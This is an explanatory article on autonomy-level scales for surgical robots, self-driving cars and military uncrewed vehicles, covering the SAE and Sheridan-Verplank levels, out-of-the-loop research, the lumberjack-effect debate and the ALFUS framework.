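# Levels of autonomy in medical devices and self-driving vehicles, and their limits in unstructured or hostile missions

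## What an autonomy level describes

An autonomy level is a numbered category that specifies which parts of a task a machine does and which a person does. Engineers, standards bodies and regulators have written scales for cars, surgical robots, medical software and military vehicles. Most scales begin with a person doing everything, sometimes from a distance, and end with a machine working alone. The best-known scale, for cars, runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and a widely used one for surgical robots has the same six steps. Lawmakers use the levels to define which vehicles a rule covers, and engineers use them as shorthand for what the user still has to do.

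### Automation, autonomy and remote control

Automation means that a machine does work a person would otherwise do. A closed-loop insulin pump, for example, reads the patient's blood sugar from a sensor and adjusts the dose by itself. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its surroundings and act toward its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators, and treats it as the part of automation that involves active decision making. A welding robot in a factory corrects its own movements by feedback, but it has little to decide because engineers have arranged the workspace so that almost nothing unexpected can happen. A delivery robot on a sidewalk works in an unstructured environment, meaning a place whose layout and events nobody can list or map beforehand. In a hostile mission,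 an opponent is also trying to make the machine fail.

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance, using sensors on the machine and a communication link. The machine may be elaborate, but the person directs its movements. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and watches while a computer controls the machine for short periods, and the person can override the computer. For example, a drone operator clicks a point on a map and the aircraft flies itself there. Dividing a task between human and machine is called function allocation, and an autonomy level is a label for one common way of doing it.

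Writers do not use "autonomous" consistently. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels for cars, avoids the word and uses "driving automation" instead. It explains that roboticists had long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but that people then stretched the word to cover whole vehicles, including some that depend on outside communication for important functions. Some writers reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws apply it from about Level 3 up. Gammelli and colleagues include a Waymo self-driving car among their pictures of autonomous robots.

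The levels themselves are also used loosely. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) presents the car scale as levels of "autonomy" and describes Level 4 as fully autonomous but in need of supervision. Under the SAE definition, a Level 4 system handles its own failures and nobody has to supervise it. Li also gives traditional cruise control as an example of Level 1, while SAE International puts it at Level 0 because cruise control does not respond to other traffic. When an article gives a level number, it therefore helps to check what the person is still supposed to do.

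### One wound, from remote control to a robot working alone

Suturing shows how the division of work between people and robots changes along an autonomy scale. To close a wound, a person or robot must choose where each stitch goes, pass a curved needle through both edges, pull the thread tight, and notice and fix any stitch that goes wrong. The questions for any suturing robot are therefore who acts, who decides, who watches and who takes over after a failure.

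A surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci, a surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera image from inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls that direct the instruments. *STITCH 2.0* (Hari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that surgeons used the da Vinci in more than 2.6 million procedures in 2024, all under complete human control. This is teleoperation, which is Level 0 on the surgical scale. Most commercial surgical robots are still at Level 0, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

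*SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a robot do the sewing while a person chooses each stitch by marking on the camera image where the needle should go in and come out. One part of the software then selects the next step, and another generates the arm movements. The team used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot and trained the software on 1,890 recorded demonstrations, in which people operated the robot to pick up a needle, pass it through a practice pad and tie a knot. Some demonstrations began from a failed position so that the software could learn to recover. ACT, one of the learned models the team tried, drove the needle through both sides of the wound in nine of ten attempts and pulled it clear in seven. When a step failed, a person reset the equipment by hand before the next one.

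The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, also makes some of the decisions. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues used it to sew two ends of bowel together through small openings in the body. STAR waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, images the tissue and generates two stitching plans, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discards any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue. The operator picks a plan, and the robot then places the stitches one at a time while an assistant clears the loose thread. If the tissue has shifted by more than 3 millimeters after a stitch, the robot prompts the operator to start a new plan. The operator also watches for missed stitches and repeats them after nudging the tool into position.

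STAR placed 83 percent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel, but only 66 percent in four live pigs, partly because of swelling, leaking gas and differences in the animals' size. For safety, the team also gave the operator more to do in the pigs, including fine-tuning the robot's position before the first stitch and approving the firing of the needle. An autonomy level describes how the robot and its operator divide the work, which can change even when the hardware stays the same.

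In the system built by Hari and colleagues, the operator no longer chooses the plan. The system builds a three-dimensional model of the wound from two cameras, finds its center line, spaces six stitches evenly along it and calculates where the needle should enter and leave. An earlier version needed a person to supply those points. Over 15 trials on a straight, raised practice wound, the robot averaged 4.87 good stitches and closed 74.4 percent of the gap. When the team allowed two human interventions per trial, it averaged six stitches and closed the wound completely. The method assumes that a surgeon is watching closely and can take over immediately.

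Those two interventions made a difference because a person who corrects an occasional failed step stops errors from accumulating. Hari and colleagues note that researchers have automated several single steps of suturing with success rates above 90 percent, but that errors accumulate when the steps follow one another. If a stitch took five steps and each succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole stitch would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

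A robot that decided and sewed alone would have to work without that person. As a step toward this, Saeidi and colleagues propose a STAR that detects a missed stitch and repeats it without help. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* reported that autonomous surgery was still experimental as of December 2026. Its main example, a Johns Hopkins University robot called SRT-H, completed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal in all eight of its trials, but on animal tissue outside the body. In the suturing experiments, the machine first took over handling the needle and later choosing the stitches, while people watched throughout and stepped in when something went wrong.

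### When the machine reaches its limits

Much of the vocabulary for failures comes from driving. It starts with the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and reacting to the road, but not choosing the destination or route. Three other terms describe where a machine can do this task and what happens when it no longer can.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed a driving feature, such as road type, weather, speed, time of day and geographic area. A traffic-jam feature might work only in slow freeway traffic, in fair weather and with clear lane markings, so the car would leave the domain when traffic sped up.

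Fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its operational design domain. For example, if the traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash it cannot handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes the wheel and steers around the scene. In other designs, the car has to manage the fallback itself. The levels for cars depend heavily on whether the manufacturer planned for the person or the car to do this. That planned division of roles, called the design intent, can differ from what happens on the road, where a driver who is supposed to be ready may have fallen asleep.

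A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state to which a person or the system brings a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car in a city center that has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Fallback does not always end in a minimal risk condition, since the driver at the crash scene drove on. The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists a mechanical breakdown and a driver who ignores a request to take over among the reasons for stopping.

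The SAE definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify where the vehicle should stop. A car may halt in its own lane, move out of traffic or return to its depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. Stopping in a busy lane exposes people to quite different dangers than parking on the shoulder, yet both can count as reaching a minimal risk condition. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) mentions an earlier proposal to define the term more clearly with a hierarchy of such conditions.

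### Autonomy, capability and where the human sits

A level number indicates how much of the task the machine does. People often mistake it for a measure of how good the machine is or a sign of whether a human is nearby.

STAR is a useful check on the first mistake because Saeidi and colleagues also had surgeons do the same job on artificial bowel with a da Vinci. The surgeons took 32 minutes on average and STAR took 55, partly because of replanning and supervision. But STAR needed fewer corrections per stitch (0.17 against 0.44) and spaced its stitches more evenly. The samples were small, with five runs by STAR and four by surgeons, but they are enough to show that the robot with more autonomy can be both slower and more consistent.

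More autonomy can also make the result worse. When Haworth and colleagues ran their suturing robot without the human's marks, the software chose where to place the needle based on its training data. For π0, another of their models, the average distance between the intended and actual entry points rose from 1.0 to 3.9 millimeters.

SAE International classes driverless airport shuttles at Level 4 and points out that they have run for decades on tracks with barriers that keep everything else out. The shuttles need no human to step in because their surroundings are so simple. A Level 3 car that drives itself on open roads, among other traffic and in bad weather, is harder to build even though its level is lower.

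The human's location does not determine a vehicle's level of autonomy. A car that a person drives from an office over a wireless link is empty but has no autonomy. Remote driving "is not driving automation," according to the SAE standard, and BSI (2023) repeats the phrase in its own vocabulary. Conversely, SAE International considers someone in the driver's seat a passenger while a Level 4 feature is engaged. It objected to the term "unmanned" because the word does not distinguish an empty car with a remote driver from an empty car that drives itself.

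Even "remote" has no settled meaning. Under SAE International's definition, a person standing beside a car and holding down a key fob button while it parks is a remote driver. BSI's definition requires the driver to be beyond visual line of sight. SAE avoided the word "teleoperation" because it found no consistent definition in the literature.

In July 2026, surgeons used humanoid robots to operate on living pigs, and the news coverage gave a clear example of the confusion. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reported that the robots had performed the surgeries. The New York Sun's headline, on Joseph Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026), went further, although the line beneath it explained that skilled surgeons had controlled the robots remotely. On the surgical scale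 this was Level 0, the same as an ordinary da Vinci operation with the surgeon a few steps from the patient, because moving the surgeon farther away does not make the robot more autonomous. The da Vinci itself began as a plan for surgeons to operate on wounded soldiers from a distance, according to the review *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions*, before the company turned to minimally invasive surgery.

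In remote assistance, a person advises a driverless vehicle without steering or braking it. SAE International describes a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all of the driving throughout and keeps its Level 4 classification.

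## The first scales, from undersea remote control, 1978 to 2000

Engineers began numbering the steps between remote control and full automation in the 1970s, while working on machines for use on the seabed. The best-known early scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a 188-page report written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a US Navy contract. Most of the report deals with cameras, mechanical arms, communication links and programming languages, and the ten levels that made it famous appear in a single table.

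### Why the operator needed a computer

In 1966 a hydrogen bomb fell into the sea off Palomares, Spain. The crewed submersible Alvin found it on a steep slope, still tied to a parachute that drifted in the current. Alvin got tangled in the parachute while attaching a marker, and then kept its distance. CURV, an uncrewed, remotely controlled vehicle, attached the lines and raised the bomb. Brooks and Sheridan (1979) tell this story in *Superman* to show what remote vehicles could do, and add that the number in use grew from a handful to more than 50 within a decade.

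Brooks and Sheridan estimated that divers still did manual work about four times as fast as any underwater vehicle with mechanical arms, crewed or not. But below about 100 meters a diver needs elaborate equipment, and many commercial divers were dying in the North Sea. For a welding job, a remote vehicle had the lowest cost per hour on the bottom at any depth beyond roughly 40 meters. The hourly cost overstates the vehicle's advantage, since a machine that needs four times as many hours may save no money.

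A person on the surface could see and think for the vehicle if the link was good enough, but often it was not. Murky water spoiled the camera image, and a long cable weighed the vehicle down. Without a cable, the vehicle had to communicate by sound, which travels about 1,600 meters per second in water. At a depth of 1,600 meters, a command took one second to go down, and the first part of the picture took another second to come up. The sound channel carried about 30,000 bits per second, a hundredth of what an optical fiber could carry, so a coarse picture of 128 by 128 dots needed two more seconds. An operator who nudged the arm would see the result about four seconds later. Experiments on remote manipulation in space had shown that a delay could make a task take four times as long or more.

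A computer could not do all the work either. Ordinary automation could handle undersea tasks that were the same every time, but many others varied, and in 1978 nobody knew how to build a robot that could do those alone.

Supervisory control addressed both problems. Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed it in 1967 for deep space, where radio delays cause the same trouble. The operator's short instructions need few bits, and the computer near the arm sends back only the information that matters. The delay does less harm because the computer makes quick corrections on the seabed.

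### A program for taking off a nut

Thurston Brooks built such a system, called SUPERMAN, for a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised. The operator could steer its mechanical arm by hand or write a program for it by moving the arm and pressing buttons. One of the example programs takes a nut off a bolt:

1. The hand grips the nut with a set force and turns it half a turn.
2. The arm pulls back a little, away from the bolt.
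3. The computer checks the force on the arm. If the nut resists the pull, it is still on the thread, so the arm moves forward again, lets go, returns to its first position and repeats the cycle.
4. If the nut does not resist, it has come free and the program ends.

A second program carries the nut to a box and drops it in. The operator can join the two programs, assign them to one button and watch them run. The operator can take control of the arm immediately by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

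The box is always in the same place, so the computer can store its position once, but the nut could be anywhere. Brooks and Sheridan call removing the nut a relative task, one in which the movements stay the same but the starting point changes. The operator places the hand on the nut before pressing the button, and the computer shifts the recorded movements to fit. A camera and image-processing software might have found the nut instead, but Brooks and Sheridan thought such systems would be too complicated, unreliable and expensive to be useful for many years.

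In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, a paper on tests of the system, Brooks and Sheridan describe the operator as handling the unpredictable parts of a task while the machine does the well-defined parts under supervision. The tests in the 1979 report covered six jobs, including fetching a tool, turning a valve and digging, with one or two camera views and four kinds of manual control. Even with a clear view and no delay, adding the computer improved performance over every kind of manual control except one, in which the arm copied the movements of a second arm in the operator's hand and let the operator feel the forces on it.

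Those tests did not include the delays and poor pictures that had motivated the work, and Brooks and Sheridan expected supervisory control to help more under those conditions. They also wanted a remote vehicle to continue the task, stop or return to the surface by itself if the link failed. Engineers of driverless cars later called this problem fallback.

### The ten levels of 1978

Sheridan and Verplank's table describes one decision at a time. It breaks the decision into pieces, such as finding the options, choosing one, approving it, starting the action and reporting what happened, and gives each piece to the human or the computer. In other words:

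| Level | What the human does | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the options, chooses one and starts the action | Plays no part in the decision, but may carry out the action afterward |
| 2 | Asks for options, chooses one and starts the action | Finds the options |
| 3 | Chooses an option, with or without following the advice, and starts the action | Finds the options and recommends one |
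| 4 | Accepts or rejects the choice and, after accepting, starts the action | Chooses an action |
| 5 | Accepts or rejects the choice | Chooses an action and starts it if the human accepts |
| 6 | Can stop the action within a set time | Chooses an action, announces it and starts it unless the human objects in time |
| 7 | Requests the job and receives a report | Does the whole job and always reports |
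| 8 | Requests the job and can ask for a report | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Requests the job | Does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the human should know |
| 10 | Has no required part | Judges whether to do the job at all, does it, and judges whether to report |

The steps between levels change different things. Up to Level 4 the human starts the action, and from Level 5 the computer does. At Level 6 the computer takes the human's silence as consent, which matters a great deal if the human is busy or the link is slow. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human finds out afterward.

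Most later writers use a shorter version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It replaces the separate columns for human and computer with a single list and changes some of the levels. At Level 3 the computer now narrows the options to a few, and recommending a single option moves up to Level 4. At Level 10 the computer now acts on its own and ignores the human.

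At Level 1 of the 1978 table, a human makes the decision and then turns the action over to a computer. At Level 1 of the 2000 list, the computer gives no help at all. In the nut program, the operator decides to remove the nut and the computer does the physical work, so for that decision the program belongs at Level 1 of the original table but not of the later list. The program also decides, after every half turn, whether the nut needs another, and acts without asking anyone, which puts it at Level 7 or higher for that decision. The same program can therefore be near both ends of the scale within a minute, depending on which decision is rated.

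### Four functions instead of one decision

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, wanted a scale for a wider range of work, including piloting, air traffic control and manufacturing as well as remote control. They divided the work into four functions, which a scheme for surgical robots later borrowed. Monitoring means scanning displays to see what state the system is in. Generating means coming up with options or strategies, selecting means deciding on one, and implementing means carrying it out. Each level gives every function to the human, the computer or both. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, set out the ten combinations:

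| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
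| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

This is much more informative about the machines described so far. The nut program is close to batch processing, because a person decides what to do and a computer does it. The suturing robot STAR is close to a rigid system, because it calculates two stitching plans and its operator picks one but cannot choose a third.

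A higher level in the table does not always mean more work for the computer. From Level 3 to Level 4, the computer begins to help generate options but does less of the implementing. From Level 7 to Level 8, the computer takes over the selection, but the human takes back part of the generating. Endsley and Kaber had to order the combinations to number them, and a different order would have been defensible in places.

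The labels can also be misleading. Brooks and Sheridan called the nut program supervisory control, but on this scale that term means Level 9, where the computer plans, chooses and acts while the human mostly watches. The nut program's operator is much more involved, positioning the hand and then telling the arm what to do.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single number with a separate level for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each level ranges from low to high, and the ten-level list describes the deciding stage. Compared with Endsley and Kaber, they say more about how a machine gathers and interprets information and less about where the options come from.

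For example, a system for hospital patients acquires information by reading heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen from sensors and sounding an alarm when something is wrong. It analyzes the readings by combining them into a likely diagnosis. It then recommends a treatment, which the doctor can accept or change, and an infusion pump delivers the drug at the rate the doctor has chosen. The machine does almost all of the acquiring, analyzing and acting, but its decision-making reaches only Level 4 on the list from 2000.

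In another hospital, a doctor might make the diagnosis without help and type it into a computer, which then picks the drug and the dose and starts the pump. This system has less automation in the analysis than the first hospital's and more in the decision. An average over the stages might give both hospitals the same number, and a number based on the decision alone would leave out the automated diagnosis in the first. But the systems would fail differently. The doctor in the first hospital might prescribe a sensible treatment for the wrong disease, while the doctor in the second understands the illness but could miss a wrong dose because the computer chose it.

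The four stages were meant to help designers choose what to automate. For each stage, a designer picks a level of automation and considers how it will affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, trust in the machine and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and changes the level if necessary. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing some of it, so a designer using their method needs evidence about how people perform at different levels.

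### Operators who are out of the loop

Most of that evidence concerns what psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only watch a machine can lose track of what it is doing and get out of practice, so they do badly when they suddenly have to take over. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine. The pilots did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate for it. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control close to the ocean.

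Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, understanding it and being able to predict what comes next. Experimenters often measure it by freezing a simulation at a random moment and asking participants about the state of the system.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. In the five conditions, participants decided alone, received advice, had to approve the program's choice, could veto it, or left everything to the program. When the program then failed, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had gone from working on the problem to passively following the program's solution. If so, better displays would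 solve only part of the problem.

Kaber and Endsley tested their ten levels on 30 students with a sort of video game. Colored boxes of different sizes moved toward the center of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they reached it. There were always too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the situation.

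The students dealt with the most boxes at Levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped carry out actions but left the planning to them. They dealt with fewer when human and computer worked out the strategy together. Whether the human or the computer made the final selection had no significant effect. The students let the most boxes through under fully manual control. Kaber and Endsley took these results as support for intermediate levels, which they are for this task. But the 30 students did four trials each, an average of only 12 trials per level, half of them with failures, so small differences between neighboring levels do not mean much.

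Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied a task closer to Sheridan's problem, using a simulated remote-controlled robot that handles nuclear materials. They compared five levels of automation and included automation failures. With higher levels of automation, performance in normal operation was somewhat better and workload was lighter, but operators had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when they had to take over.

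### Pooling the experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level in the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. This rule cannot rank the two hospitals above, because one is more automated in the analysis and the other in the decision, but none of the 18 experiments included such a comparison.

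For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when the rankings match perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives tau for the three experiments above and the average over all studies that measured each outcome.

| | Normal performance | Performance after taking over | Workload | Situation awareness |
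|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Not included | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Endsley and Kaber | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Average of all studies | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation improved performance in normal operation but made it harder for people to take over. Wickens and Onnasch call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The benefit in normal operation has the strongest support, with data from 16 studies. Only nine studies measured what happened when people took over, and the average effect on workload just missed statistical significance. Endsley and Kaber's students were an exception in nearly every respect, since they reported more work and had better situation awareness at higher levels of automation.

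These results also suggest that a medium level is not always best. If each increase in automation helps in normal use but hurts after a failure, the right level depends on how often failures happen and how bad they are.

The meta-analysis found that the trade-off was largest where automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after people took over. This is plausible, since people who still choose their own actions should be better prepared to carry on alone. But only two of the six studies measured performance after people took over, and both came from the same research group, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule, though it does justify more experiments.

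### Does it hold for experts?

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control rooms of nuclear power plants, argued in 2018 that research should move away from such artificial tasks and toward the problems that designers of real systems face. They also doubted that levels of automation were much use to those designers, and this question became a separate, long dispute.

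Two years later, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. In some runs, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled this no worse and had better situation awareness by the researchers' own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

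*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) replied with five objections. The most serious is that the failure was in one of the plant's valves, while the computer that helped the operators kept working. A working computer may well make it easier to deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the computer itself breaks down or gives bad advice. The study also did not measure normal performance, so it could not show a trade-off or rule one out.

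Wickens and colleagues also argued that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had largely set aside.

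In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their conclusion. The objection about the valve still seems right, so their study provides little evidence about failures of the automation itself. Their argument about the earlier evidence is stronger, since Wickens and colleagues admit that it included few studies of real operators in complex settings. To settle the matter, researchers would have to make the support system itself fail while experienced crews were relying on it, and measure the crews' performance before and after the failure.

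## Military scales for uncrewed vehicles and the advice to abandon them, 2000 to 2012

Around 2000, US military laboratories began writing autonomy scales for uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Sheridan's ten levels describe how one person and one computer share a decision, but the military also wanted to know how much a vehicle could handle when its equipment broke, its orders changed or an enemy shot at it, and to state this when ordering new vehicles.

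### The Air Force scale for drones

In 2002 Bruce Clough, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, published a scale of autonomous control levels for drones. It runs from Level 0, where a pilot flies the drone by remote control, to Level 10, which is full autonomy. At the first few levels above 0, the drone carries out a preplanned mission, accepts changes to it, and copes with faults and unexpected events. From Level 5, the scale mostly describes groups of drones that coordinate with each other and, near the top, interpret the battle around them.

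Clough described each level under four headings (perceiving, analyzing, deciding and acting) taken from a model of how fighter pilots make decisions. He also distinguished automatic systems, such as an autopilot that carries out its instructions exactly, from autonomous ones, such as a guidance system that can choose what to do. In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine revisited the laboratory's work on metrics when it suggested that uniformed airmen should evaluate autonomous systems themselves.

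The same drone can rate differently on Clough's scale and Sheridan's. Suppose a drone detects a new enemy radar, works out a safer route and asks a person to approve it. On Sheridan's scale, the drone stays at a middle level because it asks for approval. On Clough's scale, working out the route counts in its favor. But a drone that did this superbly on its own would have no obvious place above Level 4, because the next levels depend on working with other drones.

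### ALFUS and its three axes

The Army Science Board had another set of levels. In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a working group to agree on common terms and measurements, and more than 20 government organizations presented their views at its first workshop. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) published the results in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*.

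ALFUS has four modes of operation. In remote control, a person drives the vehicle while watching it directly. In teleoperation, the person drives it using its cameras and other sensors. In semi-autonomous operation, the person and the vehicle share the work. In fully autonomous operation, people assign the mission and the vehicle does all the sensing, planning, deciding and acting that the mission requires.

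A level number means little without the list it came from, because the modes do not have fixed numbers. Huang and colleagues suggest five reference levels, from direct human control through an equal split to full autonomy, and let each program add its own. Their two sample lists have eight and eleven levels, while Future Combat Systems, a large Army program that included many robots, used five.

These levels measure only how little the machine depends on people. As Huang and colleagues point out, a washing machine finishes its cycle without any help, but nobody considers it highly autonomous. For this reason they rate a vehicle on three axes:

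- Mission complexity covers the number and variety of tasks, how much planning the vehicle does along the way, and how closely it has to work with others.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and traffic, as well as jamming, decoys and enemy fire.
- Human independence covers how much of the planning people do, how much of the mission they spend intervening, how detailed their instructions are and how hard they have to work.

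One proposed measure of an environment's complexity divides the number of moves open to the robot by the number that would serve its task. In the middle of a flat field, a robot can go in any direction, so the ratio is 1. If only a few of the possible moves work, the ratio is higher, and if none work, the environment is infinitely complex. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is far harder to get through. The group therefore added a separate difficulty rating, which classes a bridge only 5 percent wider than the robot as "highly restrictive".

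Huang and colleagues give reference descriptions for some of the levels on each axis. In simplified form:

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1 | Basic skills and tasks for parts of the vehicle | Static and simple, with low risk | Decides and sets waypoints; busy 66 to 95 percent of the time |
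| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited replanning | Changing but simple, with medium risk | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals; busy 36 to 65 percent of the time |
| 7 | Team missions, with a lot of replanning | Complex, fast-changing and hostile, with high risk | Sets strategic goals and receives reports; busy 6 to 35 percent of the time |
| 10 | Missions for several teams, planned entirely as they unfold | The least room for error and the most uncertainty | Almost none |

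To score a vehicle, an evaluator goes through four steps:

1. Choose the measurements that matter for the mission and give each a weight.
2. Break the mission into smaller and smaller tasks until they are simple enough to score.
3. Score each of these tasks on each measurement.
4. Average the scores into a score for the larger task, and repeat until the whole mission has a score on each axis.

The evaluator could then average the three axis scores into one number, though most of the group thought that this would oversimplify.

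Huang and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a mission to scout a route. One of its tasks, moving to a position at a safe distance, scores 6 on a measurement weighted 1 and 8 on another weighted 1.2. They add the weighted scores, 6 and 9.6, divide by the number of measurements, and get 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. A task that scored 10 on both measurements would get 11 by their method, although the scale stops at 10. One question they left open was whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

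### Two robots with the same score

Imagine two robots. Robot A patrols a flat, fenced depot at night and calls a guard only if it finds an intruder. Robot B searches collapsed buildings after earthquakes, while an operator steers it by radio for most of the mission. Their scores might look like this:

| | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
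| Robot A | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Robot B | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The average depends on the weights, so changing them can reverse the ranking of the same two robots. If a buyer counts human independence twice, Robot A gets 6 and Robot B gets 4. If the buyer counts the environment twice instead, Robot A gets 4.5 and Robot B gets 6.

Suppose an army wants to search a bombed building while an enemy jams the radio, a mission that might require scores of 5, 8 and 7. Robot A would probably get stuck in the rubble. Robot B could climb through it, but jamming would cut it off from the operator it depends on for nearly everything. Huang and colleagues propose comparing the mission's requirements with the vehicle's abilities on each axis and treating any shortfall as a source of risk. This would rule out both robots, because Robot A falls short on the mission and the environment, and Robot B falls short on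 independence. Comparing averages, 5 against a required 6.7, would also rule them out, but it would not show what each one lacks.

Even the score for a single axis can hide a weakness. ALFUS treats jamming as part of environmental complexity, so an excellent score on rubble could offset a poor one on jamming. Huang and colleagues recognized that averages could mislead in this way. For example, they recommended that a vehicle with poor perception and sophisticated tactics receive the lower of the two scores, since it needs to see what is happening to use its tactics.

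### Why measuring and weighting proved hard

The mission and environment axes overlap. Huang and colleagues list adversaries as a source of mission complexity and enemy fire as a source of environmental complexity, so an evaluator could easily count the same enemy twice. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate, mainly as a reminder to consider both.

Several of the measurements had no agreed units. The group wanted to rate an operator's mental workload as low, medium or high, but did not know what thresholds to use. It considered counting screens or mouse clicks, or measuring the share of time the operator could look away. It also tried listing types of soil, then noted that a robot that crosses dry clay easily may be unable to cross it after heavy rain.

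Difficulty also depends on the robot. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that would trap a small one but may be too wide for a bridge the small one can use, so it is unclear whether either should get a higher score. Participants also asked whether an ant has the same autonomy level as a robot if neither needs human help. If so, the level is only useful for comparing similar machines on similar jobs. Better hardware also complicated scoring, because a longer arm or a sharper camera lets a robot do more without changing how its software makes decisions.

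The group had no rules for choosing weights, so for the time being it recommended only 0 for measurements that did not matter and 1 for those that did. This is consistent but crude, since a minor inconvenience counts as much as a fatal weakness. Scoring a vehicle fully might also require breaking down every mission it could do in every environment, which Huang and colleagues admitted would take an enormous amount of work. ALFUS is a good list of things to ask about a robot, but in 2007 it was not yet a working method for measuring autonomy.

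### The Defense Science Board's objections

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) contains the best-known case against levels. The board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, had set up a task force to find out why the military was not using autonomy more. The task force reviewed many of the studies of levels the Defense Department had funded and concluded that they did not help designers much and that the department should abandon levels.

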